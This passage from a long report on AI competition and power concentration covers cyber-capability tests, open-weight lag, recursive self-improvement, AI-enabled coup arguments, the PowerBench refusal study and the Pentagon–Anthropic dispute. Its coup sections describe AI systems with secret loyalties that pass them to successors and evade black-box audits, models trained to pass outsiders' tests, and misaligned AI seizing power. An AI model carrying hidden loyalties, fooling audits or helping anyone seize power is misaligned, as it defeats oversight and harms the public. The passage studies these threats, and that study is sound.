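The Zero Energy models had no safeguards and faced no human defenders. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only eight weeks later, succeeded in every run it completed. On a task like this, even a two-month lead can therefore matter a great deal while it lasts.

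The December results do not establish that OpenAI is alone at the front, because AISI had not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. AISI plans to do so, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The cost of the capability is also falling quickly. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released eleven weeks later.

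### Chinese and open-weight models

The head-start argument depends more on how long open-weight models take to catch up than on how long rival American companies take. A rival company can match the leading model and still keep its own behind safeguards, but once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, anyone can use it, including attackers.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier have shrunk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier Epoch figure of six months to a year for open-weight models in general. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the best open models of spring 2026. One of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Anthropic's four-month-old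 Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the leading model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can.

None of the open models in that comparison matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The first Chinese model to come near them was Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16 and planned to publish as open weights later that month. It scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, which OpenAI had passed on March 5, so it trailed OpenAI in general capability by a little over four months.

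How far Kimi K3 trailed in hacking depends on what counts as catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by UK AISI and the US government's testing center, reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. That put it about 14 weeks behind Mythos Preview by date of first success. But it averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a separate set of 41 known browser flaws, the American models built an attack of the most serious kind for about half, and Kimi K3 did so for none. Kimi K3 had matched the first success but not the reliability, which probably matters more to an attacker.

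Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that open models trail the frontier but are already extremely useful for some attacks. AISI expects that models with published weights may match the Zero Energy results in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. That would be 4 to 16 months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

Distillation may help followers stay this close, because they can get some of the results of the leader's research by training on its model's answers, without repeating the experiments. It requires access, so a model that its developer withholds is much harder to distill than one that is sold openly. Distillation helps a follower approach the leader's level but does little to help it overtake the leader.

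Developers who sell their best models therefore try to block distillation. Anthropic does not publish how Fable's safeguard against it works, because the details would help people get around it. The software engineer Osmani accepts that reason but objects that a user can get more cautious treatment without being told.

### The case for a lasting monopoly

Economists have long expected few sellers in industries like this one, where training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. If two developers each spend $3 billion on training, the one with 30 million subscribers has to recover $100 from each, while the one with 3 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and still make money. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of the market for large AI models, found such economies of scale and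 warned that the market could tip towards one or a few companies. It also found fierce competition among the leading developers at the time.

That competition has continued at the top of the market. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million produced, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and OpenAI then cut its price to the same level for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company with a secure monopoly would have had little reason to cut prices.

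Chips are scarce, and a leader that has reserved most of the supply can train larger models than anyone else, however good its rivals' ideas are. The estimate above suggests that a tenfold shortage delays a rival by about a year, provided the rival's own supply keeps growing. If that growth stopped, because the leader outbid everyone or because of export rules, the delay would lengthen to two years or more.

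Revenue could then make the advantage permanent, since the company with the best model earns the most and can buy the largest next training run. Investors weaken this effect by funding companies that are behind. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Google and Meta can also pay for training with advertising revenue.

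High costs, scarce chips and reinvested revenue make it likely that only a handful of companies can compete at the front. That handful would shrink to one only if the leader's advantage grew faster than its rivals could raise money.

### When research feedback accelerates

Recursive self-improvement could help one developer stay ahead. Suppose a developer's AI systems do all of its research, and define their "capability" as the amount of useful research they can do on a fixed stock of chips. More capable systems do more research, which leads to further gains in capability. But improvements also tend to get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the extra research more than makes up for the added difficulty.

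The condition is that each doubling of total research input yields more than one doubling of capability. If it yields *r* doublings, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) to double capability, so each new doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The systems doing that research are by then twice as productive, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

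If *r* is 2, this factor is about 0.71, so a first doubling that took six months would be followed by one of 4.2 months and then one of 3 months. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes a year and the third takes two years, so progress slows even though the systems do all the work.

If AI progress accelerates, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even when its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a rival stays four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.26 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every four months, they are twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, they are 16 times as capable. With a gap that large, the leader might have no effective competitor.

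The evidence so far is about how much research AI does, and we can infer little about *r* from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Success varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to company data cited in *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* (Faster, Please!).

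Partial automation speeds up research less than these figures might suggest. If agents did 46 percent of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the remaining 54 percent at their usual pace, one task after another, the work would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real share is unknown, because OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that people chose to give to agents. Writing eight times as much code also need not lead to eight times as many discoveries. The feedback becomes powerful only when few tasks still depend on people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60 percent chance that an AI system could create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

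The index's pace doubled between June and November. This might be early feedback, but larger training runs could also explain it, and there are too few models to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved up, so the faster pace did not leave one company alone at the front.

Anthropic has nonetheless acted as though access to its best model were an advantage in research. Its researchers use Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work, while safeguards stop outside users from using Fable for frontier AI development. Anthropic at first hid these safeguards and disclosed them after an outcry. It says the block is meant to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's advantage, but Transformer points out that a company protecting its profits would do the same. The block probably hurts small laboratories most, because OpenAI and Google can use their own strong models for research.

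### Why leads have been short

Reasoning models, which relied on a new way of training, are a good test of how fast a major advance spreads. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024, and they scored about 136 on Epoch's index. Just over four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, for anyone to download. R1 scored 139.7.

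Ideas spread partly because people change jobs. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher, worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's AI work before joining Anthropic. Employees who leave cannot legally take the weights, but they do take their knowledge of which approaches worked and which wasted money. Developers also publish some of their methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a strategy in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques so that competitors will adopt them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concedes that being ahead also speeds up the rest of the field.

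Many companies can use what spreads. In mid-August 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within 7.3 points of one another on the index, which is about six months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 have since raised the top score by more than that gap, so the lower half of this group may now be further behind.

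Limited computing power also slows the leading developer. Automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments, and a thousand of them sharing the same machines would spend much of their time waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where reasoning and simulation are enough, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Training a frontier model is partly an expensive experiment. If chips are the main constraint, automated researchers would help most at the companies that already have the most chips, and there are several such companies.

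On this evidence, a sole lead of more than a year in general ability looks unlikely at the current pace. A lead of several months in one dangerous skill is much more plausible and could be enough to matter. Capability also spreads less easily from a system that nobody outside the developer can use, because rivals cannot distill it or study its answers and may not know that it exists. A developer that kept its best model internal and used it for research could therefore stay ahead for longer than the record of released models suggests, particularly if *r* is well above 1. Amodei's November proposals include a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, although he also describes a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI.

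## The power of a private holder, from choosing users to seizing control

A developer that is months ahead in one dangerous skill can charge high prices, decide who gets protection first, or try to influence governments. Some researchers think a future developer could even help a small group seize a state. All of these are called "concentration of power", meaning that economic, political or coercive control shifts to a few people, with weaker checks on them. But the evidence for each varies widely, and a company that can do one may be unable to do the others.

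### Four kinds of power

The most familiar power of a private holder is power over prices. In April 2026, before OpenAI had a comparable model on sale, Anthropic charged about three times as much for Mythos Preview as it did for Mythos 5.2 in November, when OpenAI was competing closely. Falling costs may explain part of the drop, but a company without rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

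Gatekeeping power, the power to decide who may use a system, does not depend on high prices. Anthropic exercised it when it chose the members of Project Glasswing, even though it paid for their early usage.

A developer can gain power over politics and law by influencing governments or voters. It might, for example, lobby for rules that burden its competitors, or change what its chatbot tells millions of people. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson said Elon Musk was altering the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, so that it would promote political views Musk liked.

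Coercive power is the ability to make people obey by force. AI developers do not command armies or police. The companies that have helped overthrow governments were mostly rich American firms operating in poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic" to protect its business.

None of these kinds of power guarantees the next. Anthropic could choose Glasswing's members, but it took its newest models offline when the US government restricted them. A company that writes half of a country's technology laws still cannot deploy soldiers. The economist Luigi Zingales has described one link between these kinds of power. Market power gives a company the money and a reason to seek political influence, which then helps it protect its market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, applies this argument to the AI industry.

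Political power can also become very concentrated without force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, the researcher Rose Hadshar imagines a rich future America that still holds elections. The candidate who promises the most material benefits wins, and voters are content. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears.

### Who should choose the first users

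One objection to Glasswing was that deciding who can defend critical infrastructure is a public choice. When a government decides which power grids to protect first, voters and courts can hold it to account. Anthropic answered to neither when it picked its partners, and it had no agreed criteria to follow. Its June expansion favored organizations whose failure could harm very large numbers of people. This criterion is less neutral than it sounds, because it would rank the payment system of a country of five million below a popular American software product. That country's government would probably have put its own cybersecurity agency first.

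If developers keep making these decisions, they will face harder ones, where knowing how to build a model does not help much. A company might have to choose between two factions that both claim to govern a state, or decide whether an ally with a weakening democracy can still be trusted as a defender.

The usual reply is that the developer learns of the danger first, and someone has to choose at once. In April, Anthropic had a finished model and expected others to have similar ones soon. It had to choose, because selling the model openly would have helped attackers, and keeping it internal would have left everyone else's systems no better protected.

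Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls the general view behind this reply "frontier-provider sovereignty". On this view, the company that builds the most capable models should have an unusually strong say over their use because it sees their abilities and failures earliest. Wang, who works at the company Ond Holdings, objects that this can produce "authority without consequence", because the developer decides but the bank or hospital that uses the model faces the lawsuits and losses. In Wang's comparison, official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada mostly divides responsibility between developers and the organizations that use their models, with the EU putting the most weight on developers.

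Although the word "sovereignty" suggests something broader, Wang would give an organization the final say only over particular actions inside it, such as moving customer data or changing a live system. Wang still accepts strong control over the release of dangerous new capabilities before a model reaches users, so the paper does not show that Anthropic was wrong to withhold Mythos Preview. But Wang's complaint about consequences also applies to Glasswing, since a water company left off the list bears most of the consequences of Anthropic's decision.

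The developer's reply therefore justifies only part of what Anthropic did. A developer probably knows best what its model can do, but it has no such advantage in judging whose safety should come first, which is what the objection is about. Urgency was a good reason for one company to settle both matters in April, but a weaker one by October, when Anthropic was writing standing rules for applicants. By then Anthropic was reviewing applications for its most sensitive tier with the US government, which involved a public body, but only from one country.

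### When concentration becomes extreme

Choosing the members of a security program is a long way from ruling a country. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe what the far end would look like. They define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, even when others resist. Extreme concentration then has three parts:

- **Acquisition:** AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough economic, political, military or ideological power to dominate others.
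- **Disempowerment:** they use it to severely disempower a majority of people.
- **Entrenchment:** the new order reinforces itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Someone might acquire power gradually as their lead grows, rapidly through recursive self-improvement, or at once by hacking or seizing a system. AI might have its largest effect on how that power is entrenched. Workers can threaten to strike because the economy needs them, and generals can abandon a ruler who depends on them. Both lose that leverage if machines do their work. The values built into an AI system could also persist after a ruler dies.

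By this definition, Glasswing was at most a case of acquisition. Anthropic gained influence over who could defend themselves, but it did not disempower a majority of people, and OpenAI was selling a comparable model within weeks.

Stead and Hobbs also count control of hardware as a source of power, and other companies dominate hardware more than the AI developers do. In early 2026 Nvidia had 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Artificial Intelligence* likewise finds that concentration rises further up the supply chain from the models. A supplier could cut off a developer that rents its computers, which limits what the developer can do if it controls only the best model.

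### The argument that AI could enable a coup

Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden make the most detailed argument about coercive power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument is about systems well beyond near-AGI, which surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

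A coup is an illegal seizure of state power. In a military coup, officers take over suddenly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the limits on their power one by one, until courts and legislatures can no longer stop them. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that many observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but executive coups are a more realistic danger there.

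Davidson explained on AXRP how even a small force can carry out a military coup, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most wait to see who is winning and join that side. The plotters therefore try to make success look certain, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody objects in public, each unit takes the others' silence as agreement, and the coup can succeed even if most soldiers privately oppose it.

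A dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society would not cooperate. Forethought expects that AI could replace many of these people. It estimates that one company could run millions or even billions of copies around the clock if AI systems match the human brain's efficiency by 2030.

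The next premise is that a few people could make these systems loyal to themselves. A ruler has to earn human loyalty and can lose it, whereas developers train an AI system to follow particular people or rules. Forethought separates two risk factors. With "singular loyalty", AI systems openly obey one leader. For instance, a president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, without saying what they should do if an order is illegal. With "secret loyalty", a system seems to serve its owner but works for somebody else. The most likely culprit is an executive at a leading developer, who could tell the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into their successors. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually an army would buy a system that had it.

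The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs, faster AI research or a government takeover could leave only one or a few developers with such systems. Within a company, managers could restrict the most dangerous abilities to fewer and fewer employees, and AI could replace the researchers who now need access for their work. A few executives or officials might then have access to AI abilities that nobody outside knew about. Exclusive access also makes the other two risk factors worse, since outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to find a hidden loyalty.

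Forethought argues that existing checks would come too late. Militaries will test what they buy, but the decisive tampering may happen inside a company years earlier. When Forethought published its analysis, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. In a war or other emergency, governments might also put AI into the armed forces before anyone had properly examined it.

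Together, these premises open several routes to power. A leader could order openly loyal military systems to carry out a coup, or an executive could activate secretly loyal ones. Somebody with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over military robots, or a company with automated factories could build its own force before anyone noticed. Even without military AI, a head of state could use superior AI to win elections, monitor opponents and find legal ways around the limits on their office.

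### Soldiers and factories

Arms manufacturers already make weapons that could bring down a government, but they do not stage coups. Davidson said on AXRP that this is partly because the soldiers who have to operate the weapons are committed to the rule of law, and partly because countries buy from several suppliers, which would all have to conspire. Fully autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them. If a single developer's AI designed all of those weapons, a coup would no longer require several suppliers to conspire.

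Even then, a company would face serious technical problems. Davidson thinks an automated military would more likely use hundreds of specialized systems on different equipment than one general model to control every drone. The developer would have to hide a means of control in enough of these systems to matter, while contractors and military reviewers, who already worry about Chinese spies, checked the designs. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

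A secret private army would need factories. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass production begins. Cheap robots would remove the need to find workers who keep quiet, but someone would still have to build the factories, supply them with power and materials, and account for them to inspectors.

Forethought replies that plotters need to control only part of a country's forces, since a few battalions have been enough in the past. Davidson adds that it could be enough for a tenth of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. An executive coup also might not need robots. These replies are persuasive about heads of state, who already have police and prosecutors, but less so about companies, which would first have to get their systems into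 the armed forces or build their own force. How a company would do this is still the largest gap in the argument that one could stage a coup.

### Loyalty that outsiders cannot see

A company executive who wanted AI to be loyal to them would have to hide that loyalty, while a president can demand it in public. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have since trained small open models to have a hidden loyalty. Black-box audits mostly missed it, but checks of the training data caught it. These models are far simpler than a frontier system, but the result suggests that auditors need to see the training data as well as question the finished model.

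An executive who tried this would have to worry about discovery for years, because somebody might find the records of the training, or keep a copy of the weights and run a better test on it later. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, suggested another deterrent: a model that can deceive everyone else for the company's benefit might also be deceiving the company. If the model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, the executive might end up handing power to it.

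Davidson was not convinced, because the company could teach its model to pass outsiders' tests and keep better tests of its own that the model had never seen. But Davidson conceded that fear of misalignment would make some companies hesitate. To stage a coup, a company would have to push its AI into the military faster than its rivals did, and a company unsure of its own model would want to avoid that.

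### Whether models would refuse

Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and developers could train AI systems to do the same. Anthropic's rules bar its models from helping to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's bar its models from eroding civic participation. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when ordinary users ask for help gaining power or taking it from others.

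The study tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 768 requests in English. A quarter of the requests were controls, which changed nobody's power but which a cautious model might still decline. The rest were divided equally among three types. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, somebody else loses power without the user gaining it. In a power grab, the user takes power from somebody else. Another AI model judged the answers and counted one as a refusal only if nothing of substance in it advanced the user's goal.

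| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grab, all targets | 23.6% |
| Power grab against an individual | 13.8% |
| Power grab against a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often. The refusal rate for power grabs is 6 percentage points higher than the rates for the other two types combined (3.1 + 14.5 = 17.6 percent), so something about the grab itself seems to prompt refusals. The models were more cautious when a whole society would lose power, but they still gave substantial help with 59 percent of those requests. Individual models ranged from refusing almost nothing to refusing about a third of all requests.

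These numbers do not mean that most models would help with a coup, because the researchers left out harmful and illegal methods. A request might be about winning a promotion at the boss's expense, and an assistant that refused every such request would be useless. The test also covered only a model's first answer, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning reasoning on made refusals less common.

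PowerBench is even less informative about the people who worry Forethought most, a developer's executives, because they may be able to use a version without safeguards or retrain the model until it stops refusing. Rules about what a model should refuse restrain customers much more reliably than they restrain the company that writes them.

### Rivals outside the company and colleagues inside it

Exclusive access is hard to maintain when rivals catch up within months, as they have since the start of 2025. If several companies have similar systems, a government can use one to check another. Davidson thinks two independent developers would provide much of this protection. Each could search the other's models for hidden loyalties, and a military could let one company's AI operate a robot while another's could shut it down.

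Davidson and Filan also discussed how employees who move between companies spread knowledge, which makes it harder for one developer to pull far ahead. Employees also talk about remarkable things that happen at work, so a company that told its staff about a planned coup would not keep it secret for long.

Forethought replies that competition between companies does not prevent power from concentrating inside one. Even if several companies were equally matched, a chief executive might have an unrestricted model that employees and the public could not use. If research accelerates, a lead of a few months could also become an enormous gap in ability. The record of released models is good evidence against a lasting monopoly at today's pace, but it gives little information about who can use which models inside a company.

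### Governments against companies

Companies generally obey states, which have courts, police and soldiers. The US order of June 2026 came three days after Fable 5 went on sale, which is some evidence against the premise that checks come too late. But officials knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic was selling it, and they would find it harder to restrict an internal model they had never heard of.

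In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar gives other reasons to think power might stay distributed. AI research might speed up less than some people expect. Voters, journalists and other people who have power now will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening. They may not be able to, because they may be relying on AI advisers made by the companies that are gaining power.

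The strength of governments also affects who is most likely to attempt a coup. If a state can force a developer to hand over an unrestricted model, a corporate coup becomes harder and an executive coup easier. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could have the same effect. Davidson told AXRP that companies might be in a weak position to refuse a government's demand for an unrestricted model.

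### How likely, and compared with what

Davidson roughly estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but calls the figure "very made up". Davidson reasoned that a coup might take perhaps two unlikely steps, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the technical plan working. At about 40 percent each, the chance of both is 16 percent. Davidson then wondered whether the total should be higher, because companies and heads of state offer separate routes. If each route had a 16 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be about 29 percent (1 − 0.84²). With steps of 25 percent instead of 40, it would be about 12 percent, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between those inputs.

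A broader survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), also found considerable concern. It used the Delphi method to question 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, experts anonymously rated the risks they knew about and gave reasons, read one another's answers, and could then revise their own.

On average, they gave "power centralization" an 18.0 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval, 12.1 to 24.8 percent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. With practical, affordable measures, the estimate fell to 11 percent. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

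The 18 percent covers outcomes other than a coup, because the survey's definition of power centralization includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something like democracy. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with countermeasures, which suggests the absolute numbers may be too high. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated forecasts.

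The comparison between risks is probably more reliable. Countermeasures cut the estimate for power centralization by about two fifths, but cut the estimate for reckless competition between developers by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 percent. One expert's explanation was that the organizations developing AI are often best placed to profit from it, and that technical fixes alone cannot easily change this.

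Some researchers consider misaligned AI the larger danger, because it could seize power for itself. 80,000 Hours ranks this as its top problem. Davidson also ranks it first in importance, ahead of AI-enabled coups, but gives both about the same probability. Davidson still thinks extra work on coups would do more good, because so few people study them.

The two dangers can also occur in the same sequence of events. A president might use AI that seemed loyal to take over a country, but the AI might later push the president aside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) nevertheless treats human misuse and misaligned AI as separate pathways, since evidence for one step does not establish the rest. For example, a sole developer might have more time for safety work because it had no competitors, but the lack of competitors would also make it easier for its leaders to abuse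 their position.

### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants developers and governments to adopt rules, enforce them, and share control among more people. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and militaries should use systems from several developers. Inside a company, different teams should control different stages of training, and security should hold even against the chief executive. Staff could also record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training, so others could later check whether anyone had changed them.

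Forethought would also share dangerous abilities with more people, but it recommends a different group for each:

| Ability | Who should have access | Danger this reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them | A group builds its own force |
| Hacking | First those who secure critical systems, later more users | Somebody takes over military systems |
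| AI research | Employees and auditors | Executives insert loyalties that others cannot find |
| Strategy | The public where safe, otherwise many independent groups | One leader outmaneuvers all opponents |

Forethought made its recommendation on hacking a year before Glasswing, which followed much the same plan. This complicates the complaint about gatekeeping, because although Anthropic made a major decision without public authority, keeping Mythos Preview entirely to itself would have given it the exclusive access that worries Forethought most.

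A powerful leader might remove any of these safeguards. Forethought answers that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone. For instance, a government cannot rewrite its contract with a developer by itself, and people who would lose influence would resist. Forethought also argues that many people who might take an easy opportunity to seize power would never work to create one. And since today's leaders do not know who will be in a position to take over, most of them have a reason to support protections now. These are good reasons to think safeguards would lower the risk, though a determined head of state with a loyal legislature could still get past many of them.

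Training AI to follow the law also has a drawback. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and that a country whose machines enforce every law might lose the ability to make such a break. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. Today, when a constitutional crisis turns into a struggle, soldiers and officials decide for themselves whom to obey. A government that automates its army has to settle much of that in advance, because the developers' training will determine whom the systems obey.

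## Government control without a statute: the United States in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. By August the US government was reviewing new models before release and helping to decide who could use them, although Congress had passed no law on either. Officials relied on procurement law, export law and requests that companies were reluctant to turn down. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers need government consent to release a model although no law requires it.

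### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the mostly undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had been written without AI in mind. Both restrictions were contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see how the military used the model.

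On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War) praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might tamper with government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

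Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, though the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another company. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a backdoor after delivery. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing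 the company for criticizing them, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to pause the designation under this statute. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed one company's financial harm against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict". On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and not because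 of Anthropic's public statements.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because only one statute requires hostile intent, but their findings about retaliation conflict. In practice, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

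The September ruling could affect many other companies. National Law Review points out that a software supplier able to push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay might also qualify as a risk. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to all of them. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The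 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

The Pentagon fight was about what the government could demand as a customer, but Mythos Preview raised the separate question of what it could demand before a model was released to other customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had let a Commerce Department center test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. That testing was voluntary, and officials wanted something firmer. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

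President Trump signed a much weaker version on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide whether a system was a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners.

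An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, called the change "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. Sacks also said the order was meant only for models that made a real leap in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not for incremental new versions.

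The 30 days in the order end when trusted partners get the model. Press reports often wrongly described them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order neither defines those partners nor limits how long they may have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

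Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This limits only what agencies may do under that section. It does not stop them from using powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did with export law ten days after the order. Another clause says the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue for breach of section 3(c).

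### The letter of June 12

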